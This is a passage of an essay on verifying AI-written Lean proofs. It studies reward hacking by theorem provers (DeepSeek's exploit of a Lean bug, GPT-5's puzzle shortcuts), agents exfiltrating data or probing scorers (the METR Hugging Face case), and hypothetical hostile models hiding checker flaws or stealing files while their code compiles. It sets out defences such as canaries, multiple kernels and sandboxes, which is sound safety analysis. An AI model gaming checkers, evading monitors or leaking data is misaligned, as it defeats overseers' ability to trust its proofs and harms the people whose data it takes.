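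The work mainly takes experts' time, and in a field with few experts it may take weeks. People can do some of it before anyone submits a proof by agreeing on formal statements of important problems. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a community project that does this, and its log of corrections shows that such statements can contain errors. In April 2026 the project closed a loophole in its Navier–Stokes statement. In June it removed a separate fault from the same problem, but the fault returned in July and had to be removed again in September. An independent review in September also led to a correction of the Yang–Mills statement.

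This remedy also works better for some descriptions than for others. People who wrote a theorem's statement themselves can describe what it establishes without looking at anything the generator wrote. To explain why it is true, they have to study the proof the generator chose, and its choice of ideas will influence their explanation even if they use their own words. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups had AI agents writing explanations of it. That is quick and cheap, and a second AI system may not share the first one's aims, but its explanations are also unchecked text.

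Labelling is less restrictive still, because it leaves all the text in place and relies on readers to be more careful with some paragraphs than with others. That is hard if the AI-written paragraphs are the most convincing. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how the mathematician Johannes Schmitt marked every paragraph of a paper as human-written or AI-written and linked to the prompts. The Decoder worries that this takes too long to become routine.

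The order of release matters too. Douglas and colleagues defend holding material back for a short, fixed period so that it can be released with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They compare this to the preprint server arXiv holding new papers for a few days. A commenter on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* rejects the comparison, writing that a fair analogy would be moderators who posted extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers. That describes October well, but the trouble came from OpenAI releasing its announcement first. If OpenAI had held back the announcement along with the proof, the committee could have had its few weeks and nobody would have been misled in the meantime.

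### What the generator does before it submits anything

An AI agent with tools can also affect the world directly while it works, without anyone choosing to read what it writes. To write a verified program, it may search the web, install software, read sample data and run the compiler thousands of times. These actions take effect immediately, but the checker examines only what the agent submits at the end.

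Suppose the hospital gives an agent real appointment records to test its program on. The agent copies the records to a server abroad, then submits a correct program with a valid proof, and the gate releases the program. The checker has made no mistake, since the program meets its specification. Even if the gate had rejected the program, the records would still be on the server.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A checker applied only to the agents' final answers could not have prevented the break-in.

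The usual remedy is to confine the agent. The hospital can run it on a machine with no network connection, give it a local copy of Mathlib and invented patient records, and wipe the machine afterwards. Comparator's sandbox confines the submitted file while Lean processes it, but it doesn't confine the generator, which has already written the file somewhere else.

Confinement hardly limits a sorting program, which needs no outside information. It is a much greater handicap for an agent that has to read recent papers or test its software against somebody else's server. Even a web search sends a message out. A hundred queries of a hundred characters each can hold 80,000 bits, more than three times as much as the page of text in the earlier calculation, and whoever runs the search engine receives them all. People can close this channel by restricting the agent to documents they downloaded beforehand,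 but then they have to guess what it will need.

The hospital could instead require a proof before the agent takes any action. This works for rules such as "write only to this folder", which resemble Necula and Lee's policies about memory. But nobody has a formal definition of a harmless web search or email, so people must either forbid such actions or trust the agent to some extent, even if its finished program comes with a valid proof.

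## Whether AI systems look for ways to fool a checker

An honest generator would rarely run into most of the faults described so far. They matter because a generator might exploit them. It might have a goal that a false proof would serve, such as getting a harmful program released, and look for a bug on purpose. Or its developers might have trained it by rewarding every proof that a checker accepted. It could then hit a bug by accident, be rewarded, and learn to repeat what it did without intending to deceive anyone.

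### Hitting a bug by chance

Suppose one proof attempt in a million happens to trigger a fault in the checker. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts triggers it is

> 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*.

This chance is about 0.1% for a thousand attempts and about 63% for a million. A person who writes a thousand proofs will almost certainly not see the fault, but an AI system can make a million attempts during training. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes training a theorem prover at the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, a total of 8,192 attempts. At that rate, it would reach a million attempts in about 122 rounds.

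DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A proof scored 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not, and the training compared the 32 attempts at each problem with one another. Suppose 31 attempts fail and the other passes by triggering a bug. The model can then learn only to do more of what the passing attempt did. If its chance of using the bug started at one in a million and doubled each time, twenty doublings would make it nearly certain. Real training is messier, but it can still lead a model to regularly use a bug it first triggered by accident.

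DeepSeek limited this risk in its reinforcement learning by choosing problems that an earlier version of the model could already solve. Another stage of training increased the risk by having the model attempt problems that were still unsolved. Every attempt that Lean verified became an example for the next version to imitate. Correct proofs of such problems are rare, so false ones would make up a larger share of the verified attempts.

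Rute (2025) calls this reward hacking in *A better Lean checker*, and stresses that the term doesn't imply a "devious conscious plan". But reward hacking still affects the model's motives. Developers want the model to prove theorems, while training rewards it for getting proofs accepted. The two goals match as long as the checker is sound and the specification is right. Where they differ, training favours acceptance, so a model that began with no interest in deceiving anyone can end up submitting false proofs whenever the checker will accept them.

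### The DeepSeek case

This seems to have happened to DeepSeek. In April 2025 the company released two versions of its prover, one with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and one with 7 billion. The large version solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a difficult university competition. The small version solved 13 that the large one hadn't. Ren and colleagues presented this as an unexpected success, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", and noted that the small version often used an unusual technique involving the sizes of sets.

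Lean users soon found that at least part of the skill was triggering a bug in Lean. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a forum thread about the release, one of them pointed out within a day that two proofs printed in the paper didn't seem to prove anything. Both used a command that people run while writing a proof to search Mathlib for helpful theorems. If the command finds nothing that works, it leaves a gap, which Lean is supposed to warn about. In the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, combining the command with certain expressions suppressed the warning and any later errors. Lean then left the theorem out without reporting a problem, and DeepSeek's software apparently counted that as success.

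Lean's kernel never accepted these proofs, so this wasn't a soundness bug. Any check that confirmed the kernel had accepted the required theorem would have rejected them. But Rute points out that the usual tool for rechecking Lean proofs at the time would have missed the problem, because it didn't check that the theorem existed.

The bug had little effect on DeepSeek's results. Lean users found three false proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from an easier collection. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench rankings, rechecked the large model's 49 proofs with a stricter tool, and all passed. Two of the problems had faulty formal statements that made them too easy, so the corrected total was 47, still a record by a wide margin. DeepSeek revised its paper that summer to acknowledge that the small model had used the bug.

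It is harder to tell whether the model "found" the bug in any interesting sense. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the investigating in the thread, first thought it was a coincidence. He changed his mind when he discovered that the odd expressions about the sizes of sets helped suppress the errors. The small model had been using these expressions "completely out of the blue", and the large one hadn't. *LeanTree* (2025) also suggests that the small model may have learned the exploit while the large one hadn't.

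That is good evidence that training reinforced the exploit, but we can infer little from it about intent. Rute remarked that nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, and that the model might have treated the step as legitimate. For the PutnamBench proofs, there may be no reasoning to see, because the small model wrote them in a mode that doesn't reason in words first.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) goes further, concluding that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." One case can't establish that about every loophole. If a model hits some fault only once in a trillion attempts, a training run with a million attempts will almost certainly miss it. But the case shows that developers may not notice when a model has learned to cheat, since DeepSeek's researchers looked closely at these proofs and mistook the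 exploit for mathematical skill.

### Getting the answers right without learning the rule

The DeepSeek case doesn't show what the model would have learned from a stricter check. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using logic puzzles instead of Lean proofs. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car."

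An ordinary verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether the directions are right. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which gets every direction right but explains nothing. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and tested the same answer again. The renaming makes a list of the old names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

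They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
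| Olmo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Shortcuts were more common on harder puzzles. GPT-5 mini took more of them when it had more time to think, but the extra thinking also helped it find real rules.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on tasks that a program can score. None of the models they classed as trained without it took shortcuts. But they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models that did have this training took no shortcuts either, which weakens the comparison. Olmo 3.1 is stronger evidence, because it had the same kind of training as Olmo 3 but for longer, and it took shortcuts while Olmo 3 did not.

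Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, rewarding one using the ordinary verifier and the other using the renamed puzzles. For about 250 steps, the model with the ordinary verifier did equally well on the ordinary and renamed tests. Then its ordinary score kept rising while its renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The copy trained on renamed puzzles never developed a gap. This was a single pair of runs with a small model and one type of puzzle, but the only difference between them was the verifier.

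The ordinary verifier correctly checked a specification that was too loose, so even a perfect kernel would not have prevented the shortcuts. DeepSeek's revised paper describes a similar case in Lean, where the model exploited contradictory assumptions in a badly written problem. The renaming experiment is encouraging because it suggests that a better specification can remove the incentive to take shortcuts, but developers have to know about a loophole before they can close it.

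Some of GPT-5's shortcuts looked like real rules but named particular cars in their conditions. Helff and colleagues think training may have encouraged the model to hide what it was doing. That is possible, but the model might have written its list in the form of a rule only because the task asked for one.

### Has any AI system tried to cheat Lean on purpose?

People who work on Lean appear to disagree about whether AI systems look for ways to fool a checker. De Moura says that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat by exploiting implementation bugs. Breitner called the concern "theoretical" in December 2026, saying he had not yet seen an agent do this unasked, "only publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky.

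Both statements can be true. De Moura is talking about what happens inside AI companies, where outsiders seldom see the training runs. Breitner is reporting what he has seen himself, and he is discussing agents that might choose to look for a bug because a real proof is too much work. The DeepSeek prover did exploit a fault in Lean that nobody had told it to use, but nothing suggests that it chose to look for one to avoid the work of a real proof. The Collatz "disproof" doesn't count against Breitner either, since Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* credits a person, Ramana Kumar, with discovering the bug behind it.

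Max, one of the two specialists who made the $256 bet about false proofs, says it's unclear whether OpenAI deliberately found all the bugs it reported to Lean's developers or whether its models found some while cheating in training. If a model did find one that way, de Moura would be right, and Breitner might never have seen it happen.

Better evidence of deliberate behaviour comes from outside Lean. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. A proof checker is also a kind of scorer, so we should probably expect some capable agents to investigate one if they have the chance. Nobody has publicly documented an agent doing this to Lean's kernel unasked.

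### What Max and Thomas disagree about

In September 2026, Max bet Thomas that, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof would pass Comparator and survive 48 hours of expert scrutiny. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

Max expects companies to spend heavily on training models to prove theorems, because proofs are easy to score automatically. In his experience, reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason Lean would be an exception. He also points out that code can be very hard for people to read, and that hidden instructions can mislead an AI reviewer.

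Thomas agrees that some sufficiently capable model will cheat, but he is betting that people will catch it quickly. He argues that an AI system's code, however strange it looks, can interfere with Lean only through a limited number of operations, most of which are distinctive enough to find with a text search. He admits that he gave less thought to wrong theorem statements, where such a search doesn't help much because the proof itself may be valid.

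The terms favour Thomas in one respect, because Max wins only if somebody eventually discovers the flaw. A false proof that fooled everyone for the whole year would count as a win for Thomas. The two agree that a win for Max would show serious misalignment, but that seems too strong. An honest system could write a subtly wrong theorem statement by mistake, and experts might take more than two days to notice.

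Max and Thomas also worry that training against a flawed checker could produce "superhuman liars". Suppose a company has a second AI system read each proof and penalizes the prover whenever the reader spots a trick. The highest-scoring false proofs would then be those that fool both the checker and the reader. They think a model with a lot of practice at this could probably fool many people too.

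DeepSeek's false proofs got past the software, but a reader saw through them within a day, because nothing in the training had rewarded the model for making a bad proof look convincing. If the reward also depended on a reader's judgment, the model would be under pressure to do that. Neither the DeepSeek case nor the train puzzles show whether skill at fooling one AI reader would carry over to deceiving people about other things. Max and Thomas still want companies to train models on formal proof, because several safety proposals depend on it, but they want the companies to do it carefully.

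### Planting false theorems in the training set

*A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) proposes detecting a broken checker during training by planting some false theorems, called canaries, among the problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, something is wrong with the checker. GasStationManager is the pseudonym of the Lean user who wrote SafeVerify, the tool that Tsoukalas used to recheck DeepSeek's proofs.

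This works well against a model that uses an exploit indiscriminately. If 1% of the problems are canaries and the model uses the exploit on 500 random problems, the chance that none of them is a canary is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But the developers must not reward the model for "proving" a canary, because a false theorem has no valid proof and the reward would only teach the model to cheat.

A variant is to plant a statement together with its negation and see whether the checker accepts proofs of both. That way, nobody has to know beforehand which one is false. The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its assumptions. Otherwise, contradictory assumptions could make both versions vacuously true, and the checker would be right to accept both proofs. *ProofGate*, a tool for auditing AI-written Lean proofs after their release, also uses negation in one of its four checks.

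Canaries can miss a great deal:

- *The model may not try to cheat on them.* Rute thinks a model might not attempt an obviously false statement but might attempt one that is less clearly false. The false proof in the easier collection used the exploit to fill a gap in the proof of a true statement.
- *The bug may need special conditions.* DeepSeek's model had to use particular expressions to suppress the errors, and it might never have used them on a canary about geometry.
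- *Developers may select for models that avoid canaries.* Suppose nine models use an exploit everywhere and a tenth uses it only on statements that look true. If the developers discard every model that a canary catches, they will keep the tenth. GasStationManager raised this possibility but wasn't sure how realistic it was.
- *A loose specification won't set them off.* In the train puzzles, the shortcuts really did satisfy the verifier's requirement, so a test for false statements would have found nothing wrong.

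GasStationManager's other proposal is to have a second model read each proof without using Lean, and to reward it for honestly reporting how likely the proof is to be valid. As a quick test, GasStationManager gave one of DeepSeek's false proofs to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both spotted the gap, though Zhu noticed that o3 also reported errors that weren't there and Opus missed some that were. Both models then wrongly rejected a valid proof that relied on heavy computation. They did better on a few other proofs, and newer models would presumably do better still. But rewarding the second model for being right requires knowing which proofs are valid, and this is hardest to know when the checker is in doubt.

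The simplest precaution is to use a better checker in training. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest possible verification wherever a proof earns a reward. Someone in the DeepSeek thread suggested a setting that forbids unproved assumptions, and Carneiro replied that it would work until the model learned to turn it off. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, objected that full rechecking is too slow for a training loop. Today's fastest checkers make this less of a problem.

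Rute suggests using a fast checker in training and occasionally running a more rigorous one. The rigorous check is especially informative if the model has never been rewarded for passing it. Developers would lose some of this advantage if they kept discarding models that failed, because they could end up selecting models that fool the rigorous check, just as they could end up selecting models that avoid canaries.

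People who run a proof gate can use the same idea by choosing a checker that the generator never trained against. DeepSeek's false proofs got past its own software, but another team tested one on the Kimina Lean Server, a tool it had developed, which marked the proof as incomplete. But a checker doesn't stay unfamiliar forever. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) already uses the Kimina server to score a model's proof attempts. An unfamiliar checker also protects only against tricks the generator learned on a different one. A generator that is deliberately looking for a bug can study whichever checker the gate uses.

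## A full-scale case: the Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the theorem that Alice wanted to put to her one-bit box. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a proof that nobody had read. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it.

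That was very fast. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how long it took to check a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up 99% sure it was correct. Thomas Hales, one of its authors, then had a computer check it, which took from 2003 to 2014.

People had ordinary reasons to doubt the new proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that somebody claims to have proved the hypothesis every year and is almost always wrong. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had gone public the day before. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical interpretation. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert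 in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". So neither his word nor Claude's was enough to establish that the proof was correct.

Kevin Buzzard had published a set of tests for such claims eight days earlier, on his blog. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. It argues that Lean code contains an important signal, but that people have to run some tests first if an AI system wrote it. The joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four criteria:

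1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Nothing suggests that Claude was trying to deceive anyone. But a proof gate is supposed to work even if the generator is hostile, so each test should also be judged by how well it would have worked against a deceptive Claude.

### A statement that Claude didn't write

The easiest way to cheat is to prove something else and call it the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that this is very easy to do in Lean. Alpöge's main theorem uses the definition in Mathlib, which Mathlib's maintainers have checked. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* about twenty months before the proof appeared.

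The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number *s* (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's definition is:

> For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The hypothesis has never included the zeros at the negative even numbers, which mathematicians already knew about. Excluding *s* = 1 is more of a technicality. The zeta function has no value there, but Mathlib assigns it one under the same convention that let the drug pump meet its specification, so the definition leaves that point out.

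The statement is short only because other definitions do most of the work, and a mistake in the definition of ζ would ruin it. There are two good reasons to think that there isn't one. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about prime numbers, and a badly wrong definition would probably have got in the way. Maier also reports that the new proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields Robin's inequality:

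> σ(*n*) < *e*^γ · *n* · ln(ln *n*) for every whole number *n* greater than 5,040.

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. This inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis but doesn't mention ζ, so anyone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can read this statement instead.

A hostile Claude therefore could not have influenced what counted as success. The hospital's sorting specification failed because its author forgot about ties, but number theorists have been studying Riemann's statement since 1859.

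### Compiling 17 million lines

According to Maier, the archive came in 14 parts and contained 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Compiling the code produces the raw proof that a kernel checks. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file.

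Lean code can examine the computer it runs on, so a hostile generator could write code that produces a valid proof on a reviewer's machine and a different one elsewhere. Identical results on many machines make this trick very unlikely. They are much weaker evidence that the theorem is true, because the code could produce the same bad proof everywhere, and a bad proof can compile without errors, as DeepSeek's false proofs did.

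Compiling the archive also put the volunteers at risk. Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it compiles, so anyone who compiled the archive outside a sandbox ran 17 million unread lines of largely AI-written code on their own computer. A hostile Claude could have used this to copy their files, even if the proof was valid. Maier says a second build, in a sandbox without network access, closed a gap that people had noted on the first day. The volunteers also searched the code for unfinished steps, new axioms and ways around the kernel, and found none. That is reassuring about the proof, but such a search isn't designed to find code that steals files.

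So Claude's motives could have mattered most here. The joint statement mentions "hypothetical" malicious code only to explain that such code couldn't interfere with the later checks.

### The same theorem or a lookalike

Lean lets users override standard definitions, so someone could change what a number or a basic operation means and then prove a trivial statement that looks like a famous conjecture.

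To rule this out, the community wrote a small file that contains only the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement. Comparator also compares the definitions a statement uses, so a redefined number would cause a mismatch. Maier adds that the Mathlib files Alpöge used are byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

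Lean's documentation for Comparator requires that nobody has compiled the submission on the same machine beforehand, because malicious code could have altered the trusted statement. The volunteers could easily have broken this condition by compiling the archive on Friday and running Comparator on the same computer on Saturday. But a hostile Claude would have had to alter the statement on every machine used for the comparison, because one clean machine would have exposed the tampering.

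The documentation also uses the Riemann Hypothesis to show what can go wrong when the submitter fills in part of the statement. Suppose an organiser asks for a proof of "the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to ___", expecting "true" or "false" in the blank. A contestant can instead write "the Riemann Hypothesis", prove the result in one step, and pass Comparator's checks. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for any challenge with a blank, though Alpöge's theorem had no blank.

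### Five checkers

The volunteers then had the proof itself checked. They worked from the exported file, which contains no code to run. The results on 22 November, as Maier and a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), describe them, were:

| Checker | Who wrote it | Proved correct? | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers | No | Accepted all 175,187 modules, still working on the full export |
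| nanoda | Chris Bailey | No | Accepted the export |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Partly | Accepted the export |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | Yes | Accepted the export |
| con-ron | An AI translation of con-leche, also by Breitner | Yes | Accepted the export |

The joint statement, published the day before, lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. That seems slightly premature, unless somebody had completed a run that isn't in the log. The kernel stages of the Comparator run on the main proof weren't finished either, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run. Xataka reports that every kernel accepted the proof. The discrepancy hardly affects the case for the theorem, since four other checkers had accepted the whole export, but people certifying a proof this important should describe their checks exactly.

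Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that he compiled all the modules and examined the axioms, and that nanoda validated 1,484,729 declarations.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* cites cross-checking between kernels as a safeguard, but the Collatz "disproof" showed that one proof can exploit different bugs in two kernels. According to Maier, some of Alpöge's code also uses tactics that skip Lean's front-end checks, leaving only the kernel to catch errors. This may well have an innocent reason, such as speed, but the Collatz bug could only be reached by skipping those checks.

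A system that can find a proof like this one is probably also good at finding bugs in checkers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and it is extremely easy to test whether a kernel accepts a proof of False. If Claude had been hostile, agreement among unverified checkers would have been fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the proof was correct, so the two verified checkers matter a great deal.

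### What con-leche's proof covers

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche and con-ron on 15 October, five weeks before the Riemann proof. De Moura describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

A model interprets each Lean expression *e* as a set. Breitner, describing his abandoned checker, writes this set as [*e*]. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a member of that type. A checker that respects the model therefore follows this rule:

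> If the checker accepts *p* as a proof of *T*, then [*p*] is a member of [*T*].

Nothing should prove False, so [False] is the empty set. If con-leche accepted some *p* as a proof of False, [*p*] would be a member of the empty set. This is impossible, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False.

The proof also has to cover Lean's inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. Breitner's work on his abandoned checker left him with a useful tool for this. It constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from a fixed set of very basic ones and proves that the constructions obey the right rules. He had always found the theory behind nested types plausible, and thought the danger was in the implementation, with its "hairy bookkeeping". A correctness proof eliminates implementation mistakes of this kind.

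The guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- *The set theory behind the model is consistent.* This is the unproved but widely accepted kind of assumption described earlier.
- *The official kernel was right about con-leche.* It checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a false one through. People can reduce this risk by checking the same proof with other kernels.
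- *The compiler and runtime work.* The proof covers only con-leche's algorithm, not the software that runs it.

Breitner made con-ron to address the last assumption, using AI to translate con-leche into Rust. Breitner then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The two checkers use different compilers and runtimes. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same bug, so if a compiler or runtime bug affects one checker's result, the two checkers should give different results.

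But Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision. So the same family of AI systems helped produce both the Riemann proof and the best evidence that it is valid. If Claude had been hostile all along, one version could have left a flaw in con-leche for a later version to exploit.

However, Con-leche also had to pass a proof gate. To hide a flaw in it, Claude would have needed either a false correctness proof that the official kernel accepted, or a correctness theorem that was weaker than its readers thought. Con-ron might then have inherited the flaw. To get a false Riemann proof accepted, Claude would also have needed bugs in nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel, and a single proof that exploited all of them. That is very hard to believe, but ruling it out rests on a judgment about how likely several failures are. The original argument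 for proof gates was supposed to show by logic alone that the generator's motives are irrelevant.

### Why this was a favourable case

The Riemann Hypothesis suits a proof gate unusually well. Mathematicians had agreed on what the theorem said long before anyone asked Claude to prove it, and Xataka points out that its formal statement fits on one line. A program for a hospital or a power station needs a new specification, which will probably be long and won't have had 167 years of scrutiny.

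Checking the proof also took little computing time once people had the export. Xataka reports that nanoda took 28 minutes with 80 threads, or about 37 hours of processor time. A company could easily pay for that much computing to check an important piece of software. It would have a much harder time assembling dozens of volunteers and several of the world's leading Lean experts, who dropped what they were doing for this proof because the claim was so famous.

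Accepting the theorem also changes little in the physical world. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the proof has no immediate practical applications, although it would confirm many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis. If somebody found a fault in the proof next year, mathematicians would have to label those results as conditional again. The mistake would be embarrassing, but they could undo it, unlike an accident at a power station.

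The generator's freedom to choose among valid proofs mattered less here too. International Business Times reports that the archive is about 239 million bytes, or 1.9 billion bits, so a hostile Claude could have hidden almost anything in it. But once people have the export, those who only want to know whether the hypothesis is true don't need to read or run any of the archive, and can treat all of it as Alice's single bit.

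### What the checkers couldn't supply

Mathematicians usually want more than that bit. Mint (2026) quotes Alpöge admitting that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics." Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof is "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is almost as long, but mathematicians already had Andrew Wiles's proof to read.

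Alpöge's note gives some idea of the method. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. This may be a good summary, but Lean hasn't checked it, and Alpöge warned that parts of his account might be wrong.

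He expects that people will greatly simplify the argument, and he plans to write it up properly and give talks about it. Mathematicians who study the Lean code in the meantime will learn from a proof that Claude helped choose, so they lose some of the protection of treating the proof as a single bit. This is probably harmless in pure mathematics, but Bob was worried about researchers who build new AI systems on ideas from an AI.

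The commentary has already needed a correction. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim. By early December, Alpöge had apologized for what International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) calls a joke about the figure. ENTER.CO also wrongly told its readers that nanoda comes with a formal proof of its correctness. Neither mistake affects the theorem, but a reader who heard that "the proof is verified" might reasonably have believed both.

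Alpöge says he also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and four of the five main theorems in the archive are about it. They cover only Dirichlet L-functions, the relatives of ζ that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The name can mislead because, as Maier points out, people often use it for much broader families of functions. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, though the Russian report says the comparison tools confirmed all five theorems.

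The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't accepted the proof either. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. Alpöge hasn't yet written a paper that a journal could publish. On 29 November, TecnoAndroid reported that the institute still treated the problem as unsolved. On 2 December, International Business Times reported that the institute hadn't decided whether to award him the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era."

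## How much trust in the generator is still needed

People who believe the new proof of the Riemann Hypothesis still rely a little on Claude's honesty, because nobody has shown by logic alone that a hostile Claude couldn't have fooled every checker. Most proof gates leave their users in a similar position. A simple model gives some idea of how much trust they still need, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured them.

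### A formula for residual trust

The model has four probabilities:

- *a* is the probability that the generator is hostile.
- *h* is the probability that a hostile generator gets something harmful past the gate.
- *e* is the probability that an honest generator does so by mistake.
- *r* is the highest probability of harm that people will tolerate.

The last three all cover the same period, say one year of use. The total probability of harm is *ah* + (1 − *a*)*e*, and it mustn't be more than *r*. If *h* is greater than *e*, this means that

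> *a* ≤ (*r* − *e*) / (*h* − *e*).

Suppose people tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and honest mistakes have a one in a million chance of causing it:

| Chance that a hostile generator succeeds (*h*) | Highest tolerable chance that the generator is hostile (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 100% (no effective barrier) | About 0.01% |
| 50% | About 0.02% |
| 1% | About 1% |
| 0.1% | About 10% |
| 0.01% or less | Any, including 100% |

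The generator's motives are irrelevant exactly when *h* is no greater than *r*, because people could then safely use a generator they knew to be hostile. When *h* is greater than *r*, the limit on *a* is roughly *r* divided by *h*. A gate that stops half of all attacks therefore only doubles the limit that would apply with no gate, so people can be twice as suspicious of the generator and still use it. Raising the limit a hundredfold requires a gate that stops 99% of attacks.

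That factor of a hundred is valuable because *a* is hard to estimate. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, notes that engineers can measure ordinary software failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 if the tests match real use exactly. But a hostile generator may recognize the tests. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, cite experiments in which hidden bad behaviour survived standard safety training. It is hard to see how anyone could justify claiming that *a* is below 0.01%. A claim of 1% is also hard to justify, but several kinds of imperfect evidence might together support it.

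### The same reasoning for nuclear reactors

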